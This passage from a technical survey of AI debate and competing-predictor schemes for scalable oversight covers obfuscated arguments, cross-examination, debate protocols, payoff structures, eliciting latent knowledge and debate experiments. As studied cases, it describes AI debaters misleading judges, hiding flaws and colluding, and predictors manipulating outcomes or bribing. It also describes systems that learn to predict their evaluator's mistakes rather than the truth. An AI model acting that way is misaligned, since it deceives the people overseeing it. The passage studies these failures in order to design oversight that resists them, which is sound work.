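Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by physics, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. To construct one, the debater chooses a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends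 the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

The evidence comes from a small team of human debaters, so it doesn't show how often trained models would find this strategy. But it undermines the original hope that debaters could guide a judge through arguments far too large for anyone to write down. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with limited computing power, one can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters could verify in full. They add that experts are often justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument a layperson could check step by step.

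### Cross-examination

The same researchers had already added cross-examination to debate, though to deal with ambiguity. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first range, and 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. Each reply sounds reasonable alone, because "between" may or may not include the endpoints, and the judge hears only one of them.

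Under cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, and quote its answers to the judge. A debater using ambiguity to hide an error must either settle on one meaning in advance, which exposes the error, or risk having its copies contradict each other. Developers can do this easily with language models by giving the same model only the conversation up to that statement.

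Barnes, Christiano and colleagues prove that cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP. In this class, a "yes" answer may depend on a proof so long that checking it takes exponential time. The opponent questions separate copies of the debater about different lines of the proof and shows the judge any two answers that conflict, so the judge never reads the whole proof. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the copies can't communicate.

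Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. If a debater denies that RSA-2048 has factors, its copies would consistently deny that any given range contains one, and the opponent still wouldn't know which range to ask about.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid hidden flaws by making Alice write out her entire argument. The debaters first agree on a procedure for answering the question. Alice carries it out and records every step, and Bob either accepts the record or points to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking people for their opinion if the step calls for human judgement.

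The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. If the procedure takes T steps, an honest debater needs computing time proportional to about T log T, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the procedure is, so people would need to assess only a small, fixed number of sentences in a contract written by an AI system. The judge uses cross-examination to look up individual steps without reading the full record. In a version without cross-examination, Alice states what the computer's memory should contain midway through the calculation, Bob disputes one half, and they keep halving the disputed part until they reach a single step.

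The basic version assumes that people always answer a question the same way. The paper also covers uncertain judgements, using the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because she estimates a 75% chance that a person would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study has the flaw. Alice wins if the share who say it does is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

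This version requires the final conclusion to be stable under small errors. If the probabilities of the human answers change by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than K × ε, for some number K. Without such a limit, errors of a tenth of a percentage point in each of 1,000 steps could add up and reverse the result. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, so it is independent of the task's length only if K is too.

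The number of human answers needed can be large even when it is constant. With K equal to 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers for the one disputed step. The authors also verified a version of the theorem with different constants in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The result is useful for showing how the required work grows with the task, but developers would need a protocol that takes far less work to run.

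The more restrictive condition is that a person with enough time could have checked the whole written argument. This rules out the dishonest debater's trick in the RSA example, because recording a check of every possible factor would take impossibly long. But honest debaters must write everything out too. A system that wrote a large program, for example, would have to explain every part in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

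### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking claims into parts but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and defends her answer, while Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

Bob first estimates the probability that the answer to the question is "yes". Alice then divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those, including how they depend on one another. Alice says whether his earlier estimate was too high, too low or about right. The protocol compares that estimate with the probability that his new ones imply for the same claim. Alice gains in proportion to the discrepancy if she named its direction correctly and loses the same amount if she got it backwards. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers. Alice then chooses a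 subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither debater can tell which is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90 percent chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the overall claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate for it is then only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so she gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

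If Bob, the estimator, simply doubts everything an honest Alice claims, he must eventually contradict either his own earlier estimates or the human judgement. The stakes rise each round so that Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses. She can provably secure a minimum average payoff against any estimator, provided that she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. Also provably, for any strategy Alice might use, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can lower her average payoff by an amount that depends on how often she answers wrongly.

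Stability here means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of error, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong. An argument with ten essential steps has a ρ of 10, because an error in any step invalidates it.

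The sum of eight numbers is an unstable argument by this standard. Each total is right only if both halves are right, so ρ is 2, and over three rounds the errors can multiply by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, which is the number of items on the list. If Bob couldn't tell which half was wrong and guessed each time, he would have a one-in-eight chance of reaching the false number, the same as if he had picked one of the eight at random.

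If Alice knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, the protocol won't reward her. The paper describes this as erring on the side of safety, since instability makes the principal miss some correct answers but doesn't help a dishonest prover. Mathematical proofs are likely to be unstable in this way, and the paper suggests checking them with software such as Lean instead. The protocol is better suited to arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence.

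The guarantee has other limits. It concerns Alice's average payoff over many questions, so a dishonest answer to a particular question might still succeed. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, by a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version by changing the definition of stability.

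### How cheap debate can be

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how many bits of the question and debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They find that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Alice again writes out a calculation and Bob points to an error, but now the calculation is the judge's own reasoning about the debate. If that reasoning takes a million elementary operations, Bob needs about 20 bits to identify one. The judge reads those bits and three more for the operation's two inputs and claimed result. This saves the judge's time but doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A bit in a formal record is also much simpler than a sentence that a person has to interpret.

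*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies prover-estimator debate while keeping the debaters' computing power limited. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to examine next. A person judges the last subclaim.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim and that the majority should decide. If the majority doesn't support it, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must be wrong or misdescribed, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false subclaim by picking one of them at random. If she instead cites 50 papers out of 99, Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive, because a single bad paper could reverse the result.

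Over d rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of ending at a false claim. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so the debate must run thousands of times to catch a lie reliably. Checking every branch of an argument with 99 subclaims at each level would require examining about 9.5 billion claims.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate for the same class of problems. It works for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning a source of answers whose structure is unknown. To make the protocol much more efficient, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

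Some of debate's efficiency may not require a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols in which a single system proves its answer to a judge who can consult a black box. Li and colleagues describe one such protocol, which works if the answer stays the same even when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong, or if those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern.

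### Learning from an unfamiliar judge

All these protocols assume that the debaters already know, or can predict, how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn this from experience. In each round, the debaters receive a new question, propose an answer, argue about it and hear the verdict. They never find out the true answer. The researchers count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

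In some artificial cases, debaters that oppose each other can never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments whose verdicts reveal the most about how the judge decides, whereas debaters trying to win have no reason to do that. These cases don't show that competition usually slows learning, but they do show that a game with the right equilibrium can be a poor way to teach debaters to reach it.

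Lechner and colleagues also question PSPACE as a measure of what debate can achieve. They argue that advanced AI is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in that class, and that its advantage over people will probably come from having learned more about the world. Barnes and Christiano's physics experts had a similar advantage, and they often struggled to turn this kind of knowledge into arguments a judge could check.

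Wrong verdicts make learning harder still. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, a few false labels cause roughly the same number of extra mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems in which each wrong verdict can cause many. If such a problem can be learned from a perfect judge with at most d mistakes, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. The debaters could therefore be wrong much more often than the judge, even if the judge rarely errs.

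## What the zero-sum payoff does in each scheme

In both schemes, one side gains exactly what the other loses. Hudson's predictors gain nothing by making the world more predictable, because doing so helps their opponent too. But a debater can still gain by misleading the judge, since this helps it at the other debater's expense.

### Shared and opposed effects

If one side receives u and the other v, their rewards have a shared part, which is the average (u + v)/2, and an opposed part, which is half the difference, (u − v)/2. With rewards of 7 and 3, the shared part is 5 and the opposed part is 2, so the first side receives 5 + 2 and the second 5 − 2. As *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) reports, Kalai and Kalai observed that every two-player game splits in exactly one way into a team game, in which both players always receive the same amount, and a zero-sum game.

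Subtracting one side's reward from the other's removes the shared part and doubles the opposed part. The table splits three changes into these parts. The first two come from the running example, in which action 1 succeeds half the time and action 2 a quarter of the time. Their figures are changes in each predictor's own log score before the subtraction. In the third, each debater's reward is its chance of winning.

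| Change | Effect on one side | Effect on the other | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal moves from action 1 to action 2, and both forecasts are honest | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.13 | 0 |
| One predictor reports 0.2 instead of 0.5 for action 1, which the principal still takes | −0.22 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| One debater misleads the judge and raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

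If the predictors know the same things, they all gain equally from steering the principal towards a more predictable action, so the gain cancels out when their scores are subtracted.

In debate, whatever one debater gains by misleading the judge, the other loses. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a misleading argument that raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points raises its expected payoff by 0.2 and lowers its opponent's by the same amount. Subtracting the opponent's payoff does not reduce this gain. Debate relies instead on the opponent, which can win back the 0.2 by showing the judge what was misleading. Whether it succeeds depends on its skill and on the judge.

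Predictors need this second mechanism too. A joint lie about action 1 breaks down only because the first predictor to report honestly takes 0.223 from the other, and that gain lies in the opposed part of the payoff. So among predictors, the zero-sum payoff both cancels the reward for steering and rewards a rival for correcting a false forecast. Among debaters, it only rewards correction, because their chances of winning already add up to one, so there is no shared part to cancel.

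Debaters play a single debate the same way whether their payoffs sum to one or to zero. In the formal game for doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set the first debater's payoff to the probability that the judge accepts its case and the second debater's to one minus that probability, and they still call the game zero-sum. Hudson also allows a constant in each predictor's score. But the proof for searching a long list of actions requires that constant to be zero, presumably because the predictors would otherwise receive it at every step and both benefit from a longer search.

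Irving and colleagues argue that debaters that remember past debates should be no more dangerous than debaters that forget them, because their payoffs have no shared part. Even if a debater uses its memories, one side's total gain over a series of debates is still the other's total loss. Neither can gain by conceding one debate in return for a favour in a later one, because the other side would lose as much by granting the favour as the first side would gain from it. Irving and colleagues conclude that in equilibrium a debater can do no better than to treat each debate separately. The same reasoning applies to predictors that could make next year's questions easier, provided both would forecast the easier questions equally well.

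The debaters' payoffs can sum to zero however far their answers are from the truth. For example, a debate would still be zero-sum if the judge always preferred the more confident speaker. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines a debate as a two-player zero-sum game and adds a separate function to measure how far an answer deviates from the truth.

### Debaters paid by the outcome

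A hybrid scheme can test whether manipulation survives in debate only because a fallible person decides who wins. Suppose the newspaper from the bank-run example replaces its forecaster with two debaters, one arguing that the bank will fail this month and the other that it will survive. At the end of the month, the debater whose outcome occurred gains 1 and the other loses 1, without anyone judging the arguments.

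This payoff is zero-sum and depends on whether the bank is observed to fail. If failure and survival are equally likely, each debater expects 0.5 − 0.5, or zero. But if the pessimist frightens enough depositors to raise the chance of failure to 0.6, it expects 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. The optimist now expects to lose 0.2, so it has a reason to calm the depositors. The bank's survival then depends on which debater is more persuasive, and starting a panic may be much easier than stopping one.

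A zero-sum payoff doesn't prevent manipulation by itself, even with an objective outcome. The debaters have opposite stakes in events, so they gain from influencing them. Hudson's predictors avoid having opposite stakes by making the same prediction.

Under the Brier score, two predictors with fixed, opposite forecasts get exactly the same payoffs as the two debaters did. Suppose the first always forecasts a 100 percent chance that the bank fails, and the second always forecasts zero. If the bank fails, their squared errors are 0 and 1, so the first predictor receives 1 from the second. If the bank survives, the second receives 1 from the first.

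When both forecasts are fixed, raising the chance of failure by 0.1 raises the first predictor's expected payoff by 0.2 times the gap between its forecast and its rival's. The debaters' fixed positions are 1 apart, so the gain is 0.2. With forecasts of 55 and 45 percent, the gain would be 0.02, and with identical forecasts it would be zero. Predictors who can choose their forecasts and know the same probabilities do best by reporting those probabilities, which closes the gap, but debaters can't close it because their sides are assigned.

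Agreement protects the principal only from influence that both predictors know about. Suppose two predictors forecast an election and both give the favourite a 90 percent chance. One secretly bribes the favourite to withdraw, then gives the opponent a 99 percent chance. Its rival, unaware of the bribe, still gives the opponent 10 percent. When the opponent wins, the briber's squared error is almost zero and its rival's is 0.81, so the briber receives about 0.81. This gain falls in the opposed part because the briber changed the outcome without its rival knowing.

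If the rival learned of the bribe in time, it would change its forecast too and the gain would vanish. A predictor that expected this would have no reason to pay the bribe. A simpler protection is to build predictors that can only issue forecasts, although that becomes harder to maintain if developers also use the same models as agents with access to email or money.

Economists know this problem from prediction markets. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen could encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether a product will be released could encourage sabotage. They work out which proper scoring rules give nobody a reason to act against the principal's interests, and find that using these rules with several agents leads to "overpayment".

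The principal can discourage the bribe by giving the predictors a stake in its success, as Oesterheld and Conitzer do with shares in a project. Zero-sum scoring undermines this because subtracting one predictor's reward from the other's removes every interest they share, including those the principal wants them to keep. If both predictors hold equal stakes, the stakes cancel along with the gain from steering. If the stakes are unequal, the predictor with fewer shares profits when the project fails.

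### What an honest player can count on

The proof of Hudson's main theorem showed that an informed predictor that reports the truth can expect a score of at least zero, whatever its rivals do. It can still lose on a single occasion, because an unlikely outcome sometimes gives a worse forecast the higher score.

In any zero-sum game that treats both sides alike, each side can guarantee itself at least an even result on average by playing its best strategy. For a predictor this is an average score of zero, and for a debater it is an even chance of winning, provided that speaking first or second gives no advantage. An informed predictor gets this guarantee by reporting honestly, but a debater gets it by arguing in whatever way convinces the judge most reliably. That is honest argument only if the judge can recognise the truth when a debater points it out.

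The theorems about debate include this condition in the definition of the judge. In doubly-efficient debate, the debater with the right answer has a strategy that wins with at least a fixed probability, whatever the opponent does. But the result assumes a protocol that decides the question, meaning the judge's procedure already gives the right verdict when someone defends the right answer well. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful only if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. This is close to Hudson's standard for predictors, but meeting it in debate requires a suitable judge and protocol as well as a zero-sum payoff.

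An experiment in Irving and colleagues' original paper shows how an honest debater can play well and still lose. Two programs were given an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that received only those pixels. The programs couldn't fake a pixel, but they could test moves against the judge in advance, so they played close to the best possible game.

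With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits. With six pixels chosen by debaters playing for a zero-sum payoff, the honest side won on 88.9 percent of the images. In the other 11.1 percent, the liar found a false digit that the honest debater couldn't refute with the pixels it was allowed to show. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues think this was because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

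That setting allows careful measurement but isn't very realistic, since the judge was a fixed program and the arguments were dots. It does show that competition can make a weak judge much more accurate, and that the remaining lies can follow a pattern determined by what the honest side cannot show.

#### Winning by a little

A zero-sum payoff can also reward dishonesty directly. Suppose two predictors know that rain has a 70 percent chance, and whichever makes the more accurate forecast receives 1 from the other. If one reports 70 percent and the other 71, the second is closer whenever it rains, so its expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Hudson's scheme avoids this by setting the payoff to the difference between the two predictors' proper scores. Under that rule, exaggerating would very slightly lower the second predictor's expected payoff.

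Debates are usually winner-take-all. Irving and colleagues expect this to encourage risk-taking, as in Go, where a player who is behind will start a large fight that probably makes the final score worse but offers some chance of winning. A debater might gamble on a subtle argument that could turn out to be important, or on a lie. They suggest letting the judge give one debater any score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score. Debaters would then no longer benefit from gambles that lower their average score, but the judge would have to decide how well each side did as well as which one won.

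With a single payoff for the whole debate, a debater that makes an honest mistake early on may also have to defend it to the end. Irving and colleagues consider using a new pair of debaters for each exchange and judging every pair separately, so that later debaters would gain nothing by defending an earlier debater's error. However, judging a statement in the middle of a debate may be much harder than judging the whole debate.

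### When the rewards don't add up to zero

If debate's zero-sum payoff is relaxed so that both sides can gain from a good discussion or lose from a bad one, the debaters have a shared reward again. That reward can outweigh the incentive to expose a flaw.

Suppose two evenly matched debaters receive 1 for winning and −1 for losing. One of them notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. There is a 10 percent chance that the explanation confuses the judge and the debate ends without a verdict. If the judge does reach a verdict, the debater's chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent.

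If a confused judge means a draw, with a payoff of zero for each side, a debater that knows of a fatal flaw should point it out. The judge reaches a verdict 90 percent of the time, and the debater's expected payoff is then 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. That gives 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 overall, compared with zero for staying silent. If the designer instead makes both sides lose when the judge is confused, in order to get clearer debates, the 10 percent risk of confusion lowers the expected payoff of speaking up by 0.10, to −0.01. The debater then does better to stay silent about the flaw.

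The opponent would have done even worse from the disclosure, with an expected payoff of −0.19. The payoffs from exposing the flaw split into an opposed part of 0.09 in the debater's favour and a shared part of −0.10. Subtracting the scores would restore the incentive to speak, but it would also cancel the penalty for confusing the judge. A zero-sum game can't include a penalty that falls equally on both debaters. The penalty would have to fall on one of them, so the judge would have to decide who caused the confusion.

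Irving and colleagues consider a different change, in which both debaters receive a reward for being honest. The judge can't independently test honesty, so the debaters could agree on false statements that sound consistent and both collect the reward. Even a small bonus for a good joint answer gives each debater a reason not to attack the other's proposal.

When a scheme for predictors isn't zero-sum, the usual reason is a subsidy. The market that helped a manager choose between two developers had one, because it paid each expert for improving on the previous forecast. Conitzer points out in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* that the intermediate scores cancel when these payments are summed, so the organiser pays the score of the final estimate minus the score of the opening one.

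The subsidy gives traders a reason to take part. In a purely zero-sum contest, equally well-informed traders expect to earn nothing, so they may not bother. The subsidy does no harm if the market only forecasts an event that the traders can't influence. But if the principal uses the market to choose between actions, the traders favour whichever action has the worse opening estimate, as in the hiring example.

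In the running example, this can lead the principal to take the worse action. Suppose the market opens at 50 percent for action 1, which is correct, and 90 percent for action 2, which really succeeds 25 percent of the time. The principal will take whichever action has the higher final figure, and the market cancels all bets on the other one. A trader who corrects action 2 to 25 percent earns nothing, because the principal then takes action 1. A trader who lowers it only to 51 percent earns about 1.05 on average under the log score, because the principal still takes action 2 and the organiser pays for a large improvement in the forecast.

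Adding more traders doesn't help, because they could earn a little by moving the figure closer to 50 but nothing by pushing it below 50, where the principal would choose the better action. Hudson's scheme has no opening estimate to improve on. A predictor that reported 51 percent for action 2 would face an honest rival reporting 25 percent, and would expect to lose 0.14 to it. Hudson's uniqueness theorem, which singles out zero-sum scoring among symmetric rules, is the general argument against such exceptions. Developers also need a subsidy less than market organisers do, because they train AI predictors and don't have to attract them.

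### Same task or opposing tasks?

The original 2023 proposal for competing predictors briefly compared the scheme with debate. It described debate as necessarily zero-sum, because a judge who sides with one debater can't side with the other. It identified debate's greatest difficulty as the gap between being convincing and being correct, and argued that predictors avoid it because they address a different problem, in which answers can be scored objectively.

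The word "necessarily" is too strong. Only one debater can win a verdict, but the designer chooses what happens when the judge is undecided and whether anything besides the verdict affects the reward. The debate in which a debater kept quiet about a fatal flaw could have at most one winner, but its rewards weren't zero-sum.

The comparison seems to reverse the two schemes when it describes debaters as competing at the same task and predictors as competing at opposing tasks. Two predictors forecast the same consequences of the same action. One honest forecast doesn't make the other less accurate, and both predictors can achieve the best possible expected proper score at once. They become opponents only when the scoring rule subtracts one score from the other. Debaters who defend different answers are opponents from the start, since whatever persuades the judge of one answer counts against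 the other.

The original wording could be defended. Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to give the same answer, and they don't assign either one to fool the judge. Both debaters then have the task of saying the most useful true thing, while each predictor can be said to have the opposing task of beating its rival's score. But each debater also has to beat its rival, so this reading doesn't separate the two schemes. The schemes differ in that two debaters who give the same honest answer must still compete for the verdict, while two predictors who give the same honest forecast have nothing left to compete over.

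## What settles the score: a recorded outcome or a judge's verdict

Zero-sum competition scores AI predictors against the observed outcome, which forecasters call a prediction's resolution. This gives it an advantage over debate, where a convincing falsehood can sway the judge, since no argument can change an outcome such as whether it rained yesterday. The advantage is weaker when nobody can observe the outcome directly, or when people must interpret a forecast before acting on it.

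### Questions with and without an outcome

If a city asks how many vehicles will use the high street after it builds a bypass, a traffic counter can settle the answer, but no instrument can settle whether it is fair to demolish forty homes for the road, or whether a proof written for human readers is sound. Explanations are also hard to score. An explanation of why traffic fell after the last bypass opened depends on what would have happened without the bypass, which nobody observed.

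The city could turn the question of fairness into a forecast by asking the predictors how a panel of residents would vote on the demolition. But the panel's verdict would then be the outcome, so the predictors would gain by anticipating its mistakes as well as its good judgements.

Outcomes can also come too late. A developer can't use flood damage in 2060 to train a model this year. Even when outcomes come quickly, a single one is weak evidence of which of two predictors is better. Suppose the chance of rain is 70 percent every day, and one predictor always reports 70 percent while the other reports 60. Under the log score, the better predictor outscores the other by about 0.02 a day on average, but luck typically moves the daily difference by about 0.2. It takes about 350 days for the expected total lead to reach twice the typical effect of luck on that total.

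A judge can decide a debate on any of these questions the same afternoon. But a judge's errors may be consistently biased. If judges share a prejudice, the resulting mistakes won't average out over hundreds of verdicts the way luck does over hundreds of outcomes.

### Forecasting the record instead of the fact

A resolution is only as accurate as the record of what happened. Suppose 20 percent of a contractor's bridges have a dangerous crack, and the city's inspectors find half of the cracks. The inspection records will then show cracks in 10 percent of the bridges. If one predictor reports 10 percent and its rival reports 20, the first gains about 0.037 per bridge from the second under the log score. The rival loses because it reported the true rate of cracks, which is what the city cares about, instead of the rate at which inspectors find them.

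The faulty record can also lead the city to hire the wrong contractor. Suppose a second contractor's bridges crack only 15 percent of the time, but its inspectors find every crack. Accurate forecasts of the records are 10 percent for the first contractor and 15 percent for the second. A city that wants the fewest reported cracks will hire the first contractor, whose bridges are more dangerous. Both predictors forecast the records correctly, and neither would gain by mentioning the inspectors.

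Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it knows about things its developers can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a system that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The system could learn to recognise correct code, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both methods score perfectly in training and give different answers only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

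Friedl and colleagues call a system that has learned the second method an evaluation simulator. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will become an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

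The second result assumes that training doesn't favour one kind of system over another when both perform equally well, but real training methods may. It shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but doesn't give the probability of failure. It also covers only training based on the system's behaviour, so it might not apply to a method that examined the system's internal workings.

Several other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The system and its developers describe the world using the same variables, the questions are unambiguous, and the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. The evaluator understands how the world works and errs only because it can't see everything. "Sufficiently capable" is a strong condition, since it means the system acts optimally under every possible change of circumstances.

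The first result also assumes that the system's answer doesn't affect the events it is about, so it leaves out performative prediction, the problem Hudson's scheme was designed to solve. Both results concern systems that state a single best guess, such as "the sun is shining". Hudson's predictors report probabilities, so the theorems don't apply directly to zero-sum forecasting, but the bridge example shows that reporting probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty.

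Debate can partly remedy this, because a debater who knows that the inspectors miss half of the cracks can win by telling the judge, while a predictor has no reason to mention it. But if the judge also makes predictable mistakes, debaters trained on the verdicts can learn to exploit them. Friedl and colleagues model a single system, so their theorems don't show how much an opponent would reduce this danger.

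### Reading the forecasts

Even with perfect records, the principal has to compare forecasts before any outcome is known. Oesterheld raised this point in an exchange with Hudson about the 2023 proposal, asking what zero-sum competition offered over a simpler division of labour. In that arrangement, one predictor recommends an action and is rewarded in proportion to how well it turns out, while a second forecasts the action's consequences and receives an ordinary proper score. Both have a reason to be honest, even if they know different things.

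Hudson replied with the usual objection to rewarding results, that the principal would have to specify what counts as a good result. Hudson thought it safer for a person to look at the likely consequences of each action and choose one.

Oesterheld answered that the principal only has to rate the one outcome that occurs, and that people can choose between forecasts without zero-sum competition. A single predictor could describe the consequences of every action, let the principal choose, and then be rewarded based on how good the result was.

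His more serious objection was that choosing between forecasts could make deception more rewarding. The predictors would have an incentive to find actions whose forecasts look good, whether or not the actions are good. Full forecasts are also enormous. If a bypass has 20 possible consequences, there are more than a million combinations, each with its own probability. The principal would have to rely on a summary, and people are inconsistent about risk even when the numbers are simple.

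Zero-sum scoring addresses part of this objection. Suppose a council is choosing between two flood barriers. Barrier A has a 95 percent chance of saving 10 million euros and a 5 percent chance of failing and costing 400 million, so on average it loses 10.5 million. Barrier B is certain to save 5 million. If the council looks only at the most likely result, it will choose A.

Unlike an adviser rewarded for approval, two equally informed predictors have no reason to conceal the 5 percent risk, but they have no reason to draw attention to it either. Hudson's theorem guarantees that the principal takes the action it would choose with honest forecasts, so a council that ignores small risks would still choose A. A planning system trained to propose actions whose forecasts people like would have the same weakness. It could learn to propose more barriers like A, even if every forecast was accurate.

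Oesterheld's alternative is still open to human error, because someone has to rate the result. If a bridge looks sound but has a hidden crack, the principal will still reward the adviser who recommended it.

Prediction doesn't need a judge to evaluate arguments, but it still relies on people to choose what to measure and to interpret the forecasts. How much of an advantage this is over debate depends partly on how often judges are wrong.

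### Early experiments with hidden information

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story, but software checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine.

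For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In the main test, human judges made 953 judgements across the formats.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate clearly helped the judges, but they lacked only information, which the debaters could supply in quotations the judges knew were genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the honest debater had argued poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations.

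*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. The judges, all language models, were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant again had to defend the wrong answer half of the time.

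Debate compared less favourably with letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On text-only questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 and made Gemma 7B less accurate. It also made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate when that model judged debates between copies of itself.

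Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe a consultant who had chosen wrongly as one who had chosen correctly. When the model faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting right ones. This result matters more for training than the comparison with forced consultancy, because developers want to avoid rewarding a model's sincere mistakes.

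### Judges and debaters in 2026

A later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), examines when debate helps a judge who can already see the whole problem. It uses 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

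Macro-F1, the measure of accuracy, gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The critic raised this score by 14.0 points when Qwen3.5-122B debated and Qwen3.5-35B judged, but by only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The gain was 14.0 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged, and 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. Two other pairs of models showed no significant change.

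In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

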